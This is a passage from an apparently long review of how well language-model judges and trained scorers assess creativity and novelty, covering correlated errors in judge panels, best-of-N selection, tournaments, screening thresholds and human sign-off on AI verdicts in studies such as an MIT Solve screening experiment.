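| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The readers showed no clear preference for either source on these four qualities. Llama gave every AI story the maximum for creativity and originality, so those scores can't rank the AI stories. On the human stories, Kendall's rank correlation between Llama's scores and the readers' was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

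The creativity figure is low partly because Llama used so little of the scale. Suppose it gave 90 of the human stories a 5 and the other ten a 4, which also averages 4.90. It would distinguish only 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Even if those ten were the readers' ten least favourite, the version of Kendall's correlation that Tutone and colleagues used would reach only about 0.43. Llama's narrow range does not explain its surprise score, because an average of 4.77 allows a correlation of about 0.6 and Llama's was zero.

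The readers' scores are also noisy, since two or three people rated each story, and Tutone and colleagues do not report how well the raters agreed. The stories were available in English and Italian, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so readers who chose Italian judged human plots in Gemini's prose, which may have hidden differences in style between the two sets.

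Llama's highest correlation with the readers was 0.31, for elaboration (richness of detail). Elaboration was also most closely related to Llama's creativity scores, whereas the readers' creativity scores correlated mainly with novelty, originality, surprise and value. Two automatic measures that don't use a judge did no better. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's phrasing does not already appear on the web, correlated at 0.07 with the readers' creativity scores across all 200 stories. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the wording is to a language model, had weak negative correlations with almost all the readers' scores.

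### Student essays

Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, tested five models on 67 essays from a master's course in psychology at an Italian university. Each essay was 2,500 to 3,000 words long and proposed an original way to improve people's well-being. Teachers had marked originality from 0 to 8, along with coherence, feasibility and relevance. Each model marked every essay three times with the same rubric.

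| Model | Rank correlation with teachers' originality marks |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek Prover v2 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 |

Only Claude's correlation was statistically significant, and that may be due to chance. Gaggioli and colleagues report 21 correlations between models and teachers across all the criteria and the total, and about one in twenty tests is significant by chance when there is no real correlation. With 67 essays, Claude's true correlation could be between about 0.03 and 0.48, so the study doesn't show that Claude was better than the other four models.

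The models' originality scores were also inconsistent across runs. Gaggioli and colleagues measured agreement between the three runs with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0.33 for three random ones. The models' values for originality ranged from 0.09 to 0.38. Many essays received the same mark, which can lower W, but there is no sign of a stable ranking that could have matched the teachers'.

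The teachers' marks were hard to match. At least half of the essays got a 7 or an 8 for originality and none got less than 5, so small differences of opinion could greatly change an essay's rank. Two teachers marked each essay, but nobody recorded who gave which mark. Without a figure for agreement between the teachers, it is impossible to calculate how closely even a perfect judge could have matched their marks.

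### Why trained scorers do better

Ocsai's 0.81 and Llama's 0.23 are different kinds of correlation, but that can't explain such a large gap. The obvious difference between the two tasks is length. A use for a brick contains one idea, while a story can be original in its premise, plot, ending or style, and readers may care about different ones. Programs can still score stories, though. In *Multilingual Automated Assessment of Creativity*, a model trained on human ratings of stories predicted people's originality ratings with a correlation of 0.81 in English and at least 0.72 in each of the 11 languages tested.

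Training therefore explains much of the difference. A trained scorer learns how the raters use their scale, including how rarely they give a 5. Llama had only a definition and some general advice about each score, and gave nearly everything top marks. Training also teaches the scorer what a particular group of raters rewards, which may differ from what other people consider creative.

Short answers are also easier to score because people often give the same ones. *FAQ about Ocsai 1.5* acknowledges that a scorer that has seen ratings for "paperweight" will nearly always score it correctly. Ocsai's developers therefore try to keep repeated answers out of their tests, and treat "Paperweight" and "Weight (paper)" as the same answer. Stories are rarely identical, so a story scorer cannot rely on memory in this way.

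Results for very short literary texts fall in between. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people and seven language models rate 200 Persian texts, many of them a single sentence about love, longing or despair. GPT-3.5 had written half of the texts. Without training on the raters' scores, the models had an average rank correlation with people of 0.40 for originality, on both human and machine texts. For overall creativity, it was 0.34 on human texts and 0.20 on machine texts. A simple formula that multiplies a text's perplexity by its distance from other texts on the same topic did as well on originality, with a correlation of 0.45 over all 200 texts.

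The studies used different texts, raters and models, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from text length and how much from training. Researchers could test this directly by having a trained scorer and a prompted model rate the same new stories and one-sentence summaries of them, with the same panel rating both versions.

### Machine-written answers

A scorer trained on people's answers may misjudge answers written by a chatbot. A person with two or three minutes to list uses for a fork tends to write a few words for each, and someone who adds detail may have thought harder about the idea. Chatbots can easily add detail to every answer, so a scorer that has learned to associate detail with originality will overrate their answers.

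Domanti and colleagues tested this with 4,813 Italian answers about a shoe and a fork, taken from an earlier study, *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026). ChatGPT-4o wrote 3,548 of them in 81 separate chats, and 81 psychology students gave the other 1,265. Two trained raters had scored the answers for that study without knowing their source. Domanti and colleagues had Ocsai, CLAUS and GPT-4o score every answer, first in full and then cut down to its core idea. In an example from an earlier study, instructions for building a miniature garden in a shoe, with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake, become "Portable Zen Garden".

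In the next table, each figure for students is the plain average of two groups, a more creative half and a less creative half.

| Scorer | ChatGPT, full answer | Students, full answer | ChatGPT, core idea | Students, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters | 1.99 | 2.04 | – | – |
| Ocsai | 2.87 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 2.63 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.72 | 2.06 | 2.41 |

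All three programs scored ChatGPT's full answers higher than the students', although the human raters scored the two about equally. Extra detail affected GPT-4o's scores the most. Its average for ChatGPT's answers fell by 1.43 points when the detail was removed, compared with about 0.3 for the students' answers, which probably had less to cut. Without the detail, CLAUS no longer scored ChatGPT's answers higher, and GPT-4o scored the students' answers higher.

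Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference for machine answers disappeared once they controlled for detail. For Ocsai, this conclusion depends on how they grouped the students. They split the students into two halves by each scorer's own ratings and compared each half separately with ChatGPT. The more creative half scored higher than ChatGPT, but selecting the highest-scoring students while keeping all of ChatGPT's answers gives the students an advantage. With both halves combined, Ocsai still scored ChatGPT's core ideas 0.14 points higher than the students', down from 0.21 for the full answers. Domanti and colleagues borrowed their method of cutting answers from Arora and colleagues, who had also found that Ocsai scored machine-written core ideas higher.

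It remains unknown whether people also give longer answers higher scores, because the human raters never scored the core ideas on their own. They gave students and ChatGPT similar average scores, which suggests that detail did not sway them much. But they gave 94% of all answers exactly 2 out of 5, so any preference would be hard to detect. The two raters agreed very closely (intraclass correlation 0.93) after intensive training in the same scoring method. A lower score for a core idea does not prove bias, because the details may add originality, as the toothpick rake may do for a garden in a shoe.

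Including ChatGPT's answers also lowered the correlation between Ocsai's average scores and the human raters', from 0.59 for the students' answers alone to 0.28 for the full set. Across that set, the three programs' scores correlated with one another at 0.61 to 0.77, so a researcher who used a second program to check the first would have found reassuring agreement even though the result was wrong.

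Studies that compare people with machines can go wrong in the same way. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, gave 24 students and 24 language models tasks such as inventing a new name for angry small dogs ("fur missiles" was one answer). Only Ocsai was used to score originality, and it gave the models clearly higher scores. Length can't explain much of the gap, because answers were limited to five words and averaged 1.7 words for the models and 1.6 for the students. The models may have been more original, or something else about their wording may have raised their scores. When Dinu and colleagues measured how unusual each answer was among all the answers, they found only minor differences between the students and the models.

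## Combining judges and selecting the best candidates

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to average the scores of several. Language models are cheap to run, so developers often have three or five of them score the same idea. Averaging helps more when the models make different mistakes.

### What another judge adds

Suppose $k$ equally good judges score an idea, and each score contains an error with variance $\sigma^2$. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of $c$, the error in their average has a variance of

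$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\bigl(1+(k-1)c\bigr)}{k}.$$

A smaller panel of fully independent judges would do equally well. The size of that panel is the effective number of judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}.$$

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as $5/3$, or about 1.7.

| Judges | $c=0$ | $c=0.2$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
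| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The effective number of judges never exceeds $1/c$, no matter how many are added. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that $c$ is zero, so it exaggerates the benefit of adding similar judges. Both formulas also assume that the judges are equally good. Averaging a good judge's ratings with a poor judge's can give worse results than using the good judge's alone.

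### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The study found that models matched more often than chance, especially if both were accurate or they shared a developer or base architecture. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because any good model can choose a wrong answer that is nearly right. Whatever the cause, replacing weak judges with strong ones may make a panel less independent even as it improves the individual judges.

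*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on language inference, which includes deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. Each item had labels from 100 people, so noise in the human labels can explain little of this result. By the formula above, nine judges count as two when their errors have a correlation of about 0.44.

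Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with commercial "decision models", which apply a scoring rubric faster and more cheaply. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even with more reasoning effort. Passing items from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. Possible causes suggested in the study include overly literal reading of the rubric and a tendency to avoid top marks, but its data can't separate them.

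None of these studies tested judgments of novelty, where judges have one more reason to make the same mistakes. If they all read the results of the same search, none of them will see a precedent that the search missed.

### Two panels checked against people

In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had models connect unrelated things and invent something from the connection. Given a blue whale and a mattress, one model used the fact that a vacuum cleaner removes dust mites from a mattress to propose a drone that removes barnacles from whales. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and o3 judged whether the inventions were coherent and whether they used the connection. The researchers calculated originality from embedding distances instead of having the judges rate it.

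The three judges' average ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.48 to 0.67, depending on the question, which implies 0.24 to 0.40 for a single judge. One of the researchers then rated 60 of the answers without seeing the panel's verdicts, which gave 150 judgements to compare.

| Panel's verdict | Judgements | Researcher agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 96 | 75% |
| Split | 54 | 50% |
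| All | 150 | 66% |

The 50% for split verdicts follows from the other two rates. When the judges disagreed, the researcher agreed with the majority only as often as with the judge it outvoted, so voting did not improve agreement with the researcher. If every judgement is treated as a yes-or-no question, an average single judge also agreed with the researcher 66% of the time.

Three independent judges who were each right 66% of the time would do better, with a majority vote that was right about 73% of the time. They would be unanimous on only a third of the items, and right on 88% of those. The actual panel was unanimous on 64% of the items, which suggests that its members often made the same mistake. The comparison is approximate, because 30 of the judgements had three levels and the researcher's mistakes would look like shared errors of the panel.

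Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, built a panel of three models to judge novelty itself. For each research idea, a program retrieves up to ten related papers. Each model rates from 0 to 10 how much of the proposed method already appears in those papers, applied to the same task. The novelty score is 10 minus the average rating. Yu and colleagues tested the panel on 98 of the ideas that Si and colleagues' experts had scored, and ran the whole process three times.

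| Judge | Rank correlation with experts | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.390 | 0.052 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.339 | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.290 | 0.073 |
| Panel | 0.391 | 0.017 |

The panel agreed with the experts no more closely than Claude did alone, but its results varied less from run to run. Using a panel also keeps a researcher who doesn't know in advance which model is best from relying solely on a weaker one, such as DeepSeek.

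The table suggests that the three models' errors have a correlation of roughly 0.5, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Individually, their scores have an average correlation of 0.34 with the experts' scores. After allowing for noise in the experts' scores, averaging three judges with independent errors would raise that correlation to about 0.47, but averaging these models raised it only to 0.39. The estimate of the error correlation is uncertain because it is based on 98 ideas.

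To compare the panel with people, Yu and colleagues also split each idea's reviewers into two groups, whose average scores had a rank correlation of 0.262. Adjusting for the size of the full group raised this to 0.415, an estimate of how well a second set of reviewers would have predicted the first. The panel's scores, averaged over the three runs, predicted the reviewers' scores almost as well, with a correlation of 0.407.

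The difference is small, but its 95% interval runs from −0.30 to +0.25, so the panel could be far worse or far better than a second group of two or three experts. This is weak evidence that the panel can replace reviewers, and Yu and colleagues accept that it doesn't establish equivalence. They had also used the same 98 ideas to choose how the program retrieves and ranks papers, so the panel would probably do somewhat worse on new ideas. A judge could also score higher than 0.415, up to a ceiling of about 0.64, its square root.

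The same three models also scored originality without any retrieved papers. Across 2,708 newly generated ideas, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.35. When Yu and colleagues averaged the scores for each of 14 combinations of generating method and underlying model, the correlation rose to 0.79. Like other correlations between averages, the higher figure is little evidence of whether either score can pick the best idea from one generator. Because the same models produced both sets of scores, a shared bias toward one generator's style may also explain part of the correlation.

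Some systems create a panel from a single model. *InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a model five academic profiles and hides part of the retrieved evidence from each simulated reviewer. Reviewers who see different papers can make different mistakes about earlier work, but errors that come from the model itself will usually affect all five.

Averaging is also the wrong rule when one judge has found a precedent. Suppose two judges find nothing and score an idea 8, while a third finds a paper that contains it and scores it 2. The average is 6, although the idea is old. It is better to check the paper and reject the idea if the match is real. In Gupta and Pruthi's test, GPT-4o's searches found about 77% of the source papers and Claude's about 58%. If their misses were independent, the two together would find about 90%. Both used the same search engine, so the real figure is probably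 lower.

### Picking the best of many candidates

Best-of-N selection generates $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Take "true novelty" to mean the average score that many experts would give. If true novelty and the judge's scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$, the winner's true novelty is on average

$$\rho\,m_N$$

standard deviations above the mean, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

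| Candidates | Perfect score | $\rho=0.6$ | $\rho=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

If judges' scores have a correlation of 0.4 with actual originality, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is on average 1.0 standard deviation more original than the mean, compared with 2.5 if the correlation were perfect. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 improves the selected candidate about as much as generating 100 times as many candidates.

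The correlation between the scores of Yu and colleagues' panel and those of the experts would be about 0.6 after correcting for noise in the experts' scores. But part of that correlation may come from distinguishing human ideas from AI ones, which doesn't help in choosing among ideas from one program.

The highest-scoring candidate's score overstates its novelty because errors in its favor can help it win. Suppose the judge's scores and true novelty both have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.4. The winner among 100 candidates will score about 7.5, but its expected true novelty is 6.0. About one winner in seven will be less novel than the average candidate, and only about 8% of winners will be in the top 1% for true novelty.

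A researcher can correct the winner's score by multiplying its distance from the mean by $\rho$ when both scales have the same spread, as they do here. Scores from new experts are safer because $\rho$ is usually uncertain.

A judge's preference for one source distorts a shortlist more than it distorts average scores. Suppose people and a program each supply half of a large pool of ideas, and the two halves are equally novel. If the judge gives the program's ideas a bonus of half a standard deviation, the program will supply about 71% of the top tenth. With a bonus of a full standard deviation, it will supply about 87% of the top tenth and 95% of the top hundredth. Adding judges with the same preference won't change these shares.

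The researcher could rank each source separately and take the best from both, but this loses good candidates if one source really is better. Having experts blindly compare a random sample from each source would help the researcher decide whether to do this.

Generating more candidates also helps less if they resemble one another. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a list of 273 concepts from papers on language models and asked it 300 separate times to combine three of them in a novel and feasible way. It produced 190 different combinations, and 43% of its answers used the same concept, sparse autoencoders (a tool for interpreting neural networks). By a measure of diversity called the Vendi score, the 300 answers amounted to about 57 distinct ideas. If they were equivalent to only 57 independent candidates, even a perfect judge's pick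 would be 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 2.9 with 300 independent candidates.

### Thresholds

A threshold rejects every candidate that scores below a pass mark. It requires scores that mean the same thing across batches. If rejection is final, it also requires a judge that rarely gives a good candidate a low score.

If a judge's scores correlate at 0.4 with actual novelty, discarding the lower-scoring half of the candidates would lose about 23% of the most novel tenth, and keeping only the top-scoring tenth would lose about 73%. A weak judge can therefore help remove some poor candidates, but a strict cutoff would discard most of the best ones.

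Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, tested automatic screening on 959 proposals to a national funding programme. A committee had sent 323 of them on to expert review.

| | Language model | Keyword rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, though the committee had selected them | 175 of 323 | 68 of 323 |
| Accepted, though the committee had rejected them | 96 of 636 | 115 of 636 |

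The language model would have screened out more than half of the committee's choices before the experts saw them. Nagarajappa and colleagues stress that the two kinds of error have different consequences. Reviewers can still reject an unsuitable proposal that gets through, but they never see one that the screening removed.

The study tested whether proposals fitted the funding call, not whether they were novel. The researchers added strict exclusion rules to the language model's screening, which may explain some of its rejections. Keeping every proposal that either method accepted would have left 464 for the next stage and excluded at most 68 of those the committee chose.

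### Novelty filters in automated search

Evolutionary search systems generate variations on their best results, test them and repeat. They can waste time testing near-copies, so some filter candidates for novelty first. For example, ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's system for evolving computer programs, rejects new programs that are too similar to those it already has.

Checking whether a candidate is new to a search is easier than judging whether it is historically new, because the filter only compares it with earlier candidates from the same search, all of which are on file. The filter doesn't have to find precedents in the published literature. It can still accept an old method that has been reworded. Wrongly rejecting a candidate usually does little harm, because the search can generate another, unless the filter keeps rejecting small changes that would have made a real difference.

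Artiles and colleagues filter on a much larger scale, with a program that ranks all 3.35 million ways to combine three of the 273 concepts and keeps 300. It scores each combination for coherence, or how plausibly the concepts belong in the same paper, and for availability, an estimate of how likely existing groups of researchers are to think of it. The program favours high coherence and low availability, which is close to looking for non-obvious ideas.

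To test the ranking, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025 and looked for combinations that appeared in 2025. When they ranked by coherence alone, the top 10,000 of 1.14 million combinations included 762 of the 2,424 that appeared that year, about 36 times as many as chance would give. But when the program generates ideas, it puts 70% of the weight on low availability. With that weighting, the top 10,000 included only 10 of the 2,424, about half as many as chance would give.

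A score designed to avoid what researchers are likely to do next should predict their next papers poorly, and Artiles and colleagues suggest that less available ideas may take longer than a year to appear. The test is good evidence that the coherence score works, but not that the 300 combinations the program keeps are good.

### Tournaments

A tournament compares candidates in pairs and turns the results into ratings. Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses for researchers to test, ranks them with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If candidates $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the expected chance that $i$ wins is

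$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

After the match, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and the changes are larger when the result is surprising. If $i$ wins, its rating rises by $K(1-P_{ij})$, where $K$ is a constant. A lead of 70 points corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

Elo ratings are relative, so the top candidate in a weak field may not be novel at all. They also depend on the judge's mistakes averaging out over many matches. If a judge picks the more novel of two ideas 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority vote from 25 comparisons will be right about 85% of the time. If it picks the wrong idea because it prefers how that idea is written, it may make the same mistake in all 25.

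Ideas of similar quality are also the hardest to compare. Qiao and colleagues tested their system on ideas from conference papers, using the conferences' decisions as the standard. It chose the better of two ideas 81% of the time for easy pairs and 63% for hard ones. The leading candidates in a tournament are likely to be close in quality, so the choice of winner may depend on many hard comparisons.

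Artiles and colleagues held a tournament among 50 ideas from their own program, 50 each from Claude and Gemini, and 50 random combinations. GPT-5.5 chose the idea in each pair that was plausible but less likely to occur to researchers. The first round had 360 matches, an average of 3.6 per idea. They then kept the half of each group with the most wins and ran another 180 matches.

| Source of ideas | Matches won, all ideas | Matches won, best half |
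|---|---|---|
| Artiles and colleagues' program | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 27.8% |
| Random combinations | 41.1% | 41.1% |

The new matches show that luck in the earlier ones does not explain the program's lead. But GPT-5.5 judged both rounds, so any lasting preference it had would have affected both the selection and the later results. Ten human raters scored ten ideas from each source and gave the program and Claude the same overall average, 4.03 out of 5. That sample is small, but it shows no sign of the large gap in the second round.

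### The check on the tournament judge

Artiles and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 against people. An automated system had run experiments on 40 of the ideas and written reports on 38. The researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people assigned to each pair.

GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of the individual verdicts, with a 95% interval of 54% to 80%. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time. The model matched the majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs.

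Given the 58% average agreement between experts, a judge that always chose the majority verdict would have matched 72% to 78% of the individual verdicts, so GPT-5.5 was not far from the best possible result. But the experts' verdicts are a weak standard, because 58% is within the 40% to 60% range that coin tosses would usually produce in a study of this size.

The check also used whole reports, with experiments and results, and people judged them on more than novelty. It provides some support for Artiles and colleagues' separate ranking of the reports, but it can't show that GPT-5.5 recognises the more original of two short idea descriptions, which was its task in the tournament.

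### Sending disputed items to people

Another design uses the panel's verdict when the judges agree and refers the case to a person when they don't. It assumes that judges who are wrong will usually disagree.

Schapiro and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of sending only split verdicts to a person. The researcher disagreed with the panel's majority on 51 of the 150 judgements. Checking the 54 split verdicts, 36% of the total, would have caught 27 of these disagreements, or 53%. Checking the same number at random would catch about 36% on average. The other 24 disagreements were on unanimous verdicts, which nobody would have checked. Checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts would at least show how common such disagreements are.

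People can also review the highest-scoring candidates instead of the disputed ones. Suppose a judge with a correlation of 0.4 reduces 100 ideas to ten, and three experts then score each of the ten. If a single expert's reliability is 0.258, as estimated from Si and colleagues' study, the experts' favourite will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The judge's own top choice would average 1.0. Having three experts score all 100 ideas would raise the average to about 1.8 but take 300 reviews instead of 30.

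This calculation assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated to the judge's. If both favour impressive writing, the judge will shortlist well-written ideas and the experts will overrate them too. The experts also need to score the ideas without seeing the judge's scores, because people who see a machine's verdict first may follow it.

### Partial lotteries

Some research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy, have used lotteries for part of their decisions. In a typical partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, fund any clear favourites and draw lots among the rest. The design assumes that reviewers can recognise very good and very bad proposals but can't reliably rank those in between.

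That assumption fits the reliability of grant reviews. The average of all an application's reviews had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65 at the four Norwegian funders. At a reliability of 0.50, if two proposals' averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the higher-scoring one is better only about 56% of the time. If they differ by a full standard deviation, it is better about 76% of the time. Drawing lots therefore loses little accuracy when the proposals' scores are close, and more as the range of scores widens.

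The same trade-off applies to ideas that a language model has scored. With 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.4, the top scorer would be 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 0.8 on average for a random pick from the top five and about 0.56 for one from the top fifth. Every idea in the draw has the same chance, so a judge's preference for one source can't affect which of them is picked, but it can still affect which ideas enter the draw.

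## Human sign-off on machine judgements

An organisation can show a reviewer the AI judge's verdict and let the reviewer approve or overturn it, instead of asking for a second opinion. This takes less time than judging every idea from scratch and leaves a person responsible for the decision. Whether it also improves the decision depends on which verdicts the reviewer overturns.

### What a reviewer adds

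A reviewer who approves everything changes nothing. Overturning verdicts helps only if the reviewer overturns wrong ones more often than right ones.

Suppose a judge screens 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are novel. It passes 90 of the novel ideas and 270 that are not novel, so only 25% of the 360 ideas it passes are novel. The table compares four reviewers who check those decisions to pass.

| Reviewer | Wrong passes overturned | Right passes overturned | Ideas left | Novel ideas among them |
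|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 360 | 25% |
| Overturns at random | 20% | 20% | 288 | 25% |
| Slightly selective | 20% | 5% | about 302 | 28% |
| Highly selective | 70% | 10% | 162 | 50% |

If a reviewer overturns a share $d$ of the wrong passes and a share $f$ of the right ones, the odds that a remaining idea is novel are

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-f}{1-d}.$$

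The odds start at 90 to 270, or one to three. The highly selective reviewer multiplies them by $0.9/0.3=3$, which makes them even. The random reviewer multiplies them by 1, so they stay at one to three.

The rate of agreement with the judge doesn't show how useful a reviewer is. The slightly selective reviewer approves 84% of the passes and the highly selective one approves 45%, so a manager who judged reviewers by agreement would prefer the worse one. Frequent disagreement doesn't show that a reviewer is useful either. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI system 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender instead of task-relevant information, but their overrides were no more accurate.

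Checking only the passes also misses the ten novel ideas among the judge's 640 rejections. The highly selective reviewer could check the rejections too, but the same skill would produce much poorer results there. The reviewer would recover seven novel ideas by overturning 70% of the wrong rejections, but would also let through 63 old ideas by overturning 10% of the correct ones.

### An experiment with 228 screeners

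The most detailed evidence about sign-off on new ideas comes from *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with MIT Solve, a programme that runs competitions for technology with a social purpose. They randomly chose 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 health equity competition and asked people to pass or reject each one.

The 228 screeners were 72 experts (20 MIT Solve staff and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates), 113 business undergraduates, and 43 students or recent graduates from a leadership programme. They made 3,002 decisions under three conditions: no AI recommendation, a pass or reject recommendation from GPT-4 on each criterion, or that recommendation with written reasons. Each screener worked under two of the conditions, in random order, and judged 5 to 15 entries in each. Every entry had a countdown timer set to two and a half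 minutes.

MIT Solve used five criteria:

1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The solution has at least reached the prototype stage.
3. It addresses the competition's question.
4. It depends on technology.
5. It is good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time.

Originality was not one of the five criteria. Lane and colleagues treated the second, third and fourth criteria as factual and the other two as matters of opinion, because MIT Solve's screeners saw them that way.

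Lane and colleagues had GPT-4 assess each criterion separately, with one earlier entry that had passed and one that had failed as examples. They instructed it to pass only entries that clearly met the criterion. An entry had to score at least 75% on all five criteria. They chose this threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, to match the organisers' aim of removing more than half the entries. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 entries (42%). People passed 68% without recommendations, 62% with a recommendation alone, and 57% with a recommendation and reasons.

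The next table, calculated from the published pass rates, shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's. The first column of figures is a baseline from screeners who did not see GPT-4's recommendation.

| GPT-4's recommendation | People alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 entries) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion (11) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
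| Reject on a matter of opinion (17) | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Adding reasons to GPT-4's recommendation made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of opinion. People judging alone would have passed about three-quarters of these entries. A recommendation without reasons turned roughly 27% of those passes into rejections, and one with reasons turned about 42%. Overall, experts and non-experts responded similarly.

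Judging novelty is much more like the task in the last row than the one in the second, since a reviewer cannot settle whether an idea is new by looking for one fact in the application. But the figures in the last row come from only 17 entries in one competition. GPT-4 was also much stricter than the people it advised, so the figures don't show whether people would defer as readily to praise from a lenient AI judge that passes old ideas as new.

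Lane and colleagues also argue that people who engaged more with an entry, measured by mouse clicks, were more likely to overrule a factual rejection that came with reasons. Their regression does not support this. Among people without AI, those who clicked more were much less likely to pass these entries. The link was weaker among people who saw GPT-4's reasons, but those who clicked more were still slightly less likely to pass the entries, and so to overrule GPT-4. The study also did not assign people to click more or less, and a screener who already disagrees with a rejection may click around to find support.

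### Whether the decisions were better

Agreement with GPT-4 shows only how much it influenced people, so Lane and colleagues used ratings from MIT Solve's judges to measure whether people made better decisions. Each judge assessed six randomly chosen entries, rating their innovativeness, fit with the competition, feasibility and impact. The decisions were therefore assessed partly on originality, although nobody had asked the screeners or GPT-4 to consider it.

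If screening works well, the entries people pass should have higher average ratings than those they reject. The table shows the difference between the two averages, calculated from the study's regressions.

| Judges' rating | People alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
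| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI help widened every gap. Lane and colleagues conclude that recommendations without reasons also led to better choices than recommendations with reasons, but the ratings give little support for this. The differences between those two columns are small, and recommendations with reasons did slightly better on feasibility. The 3,002 decisions concern only 48 entries, so a few unusual entries could affect all the figures.

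The innovativeness result is weak evidence about novelty. Lane and colleagues do not mention any search for earlier work to support the ratings, and the judges may have given entries they liked higher marks on every criterion, which would explain why all four gaps widened.

Later accounts of the experiment differ on how adding reasons to the AI's recommendations affected decisions. In a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that both AI conditions did better than people alone and that reasons added nothing to bare recommendations. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) summarise a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions over people alone, while recommendations with reasons raised compliance but did not improve decisions.

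The numbers of evaluators and entries did not change, so the new result probably comes from a different standard of quality. The abstract of a talk on the experiment, listed in TECHNIS's *Current Seminar*, mentions an independent expert benchmark. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's blog post, says four experts supplied it. According to the post, when people saw the AI's reasons, they advanced fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but they also rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced. The post is not a careful source. It says evaluators accepted the AI's recommendations 67% of the time, but that figure includes people who never saw them.

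Four experts would also make some mistakes. If they were as reliable as the average journal reviewer, their mean score would have a reliability of about 0.67. Some of the rejections that count as wrong by this standard may have been right.

According to all the versions, written reasons did not improve on bare recommendations. De Freitas and colleagues add that reasons did not help people tell GPT-4's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones, the ability that makes sign-off useful.

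An organisation that already uses an AI judge needs to know what human review adds, so it should compare the signed-off decisions with the AI's own. Comparing people who have AI help with people who don't only shows the effect of the help. If GPT-4 was the better screener and the human screeners had merely copied it more often, their decisions would have improved even though their review added nothing.

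### Anchoring and automation bias

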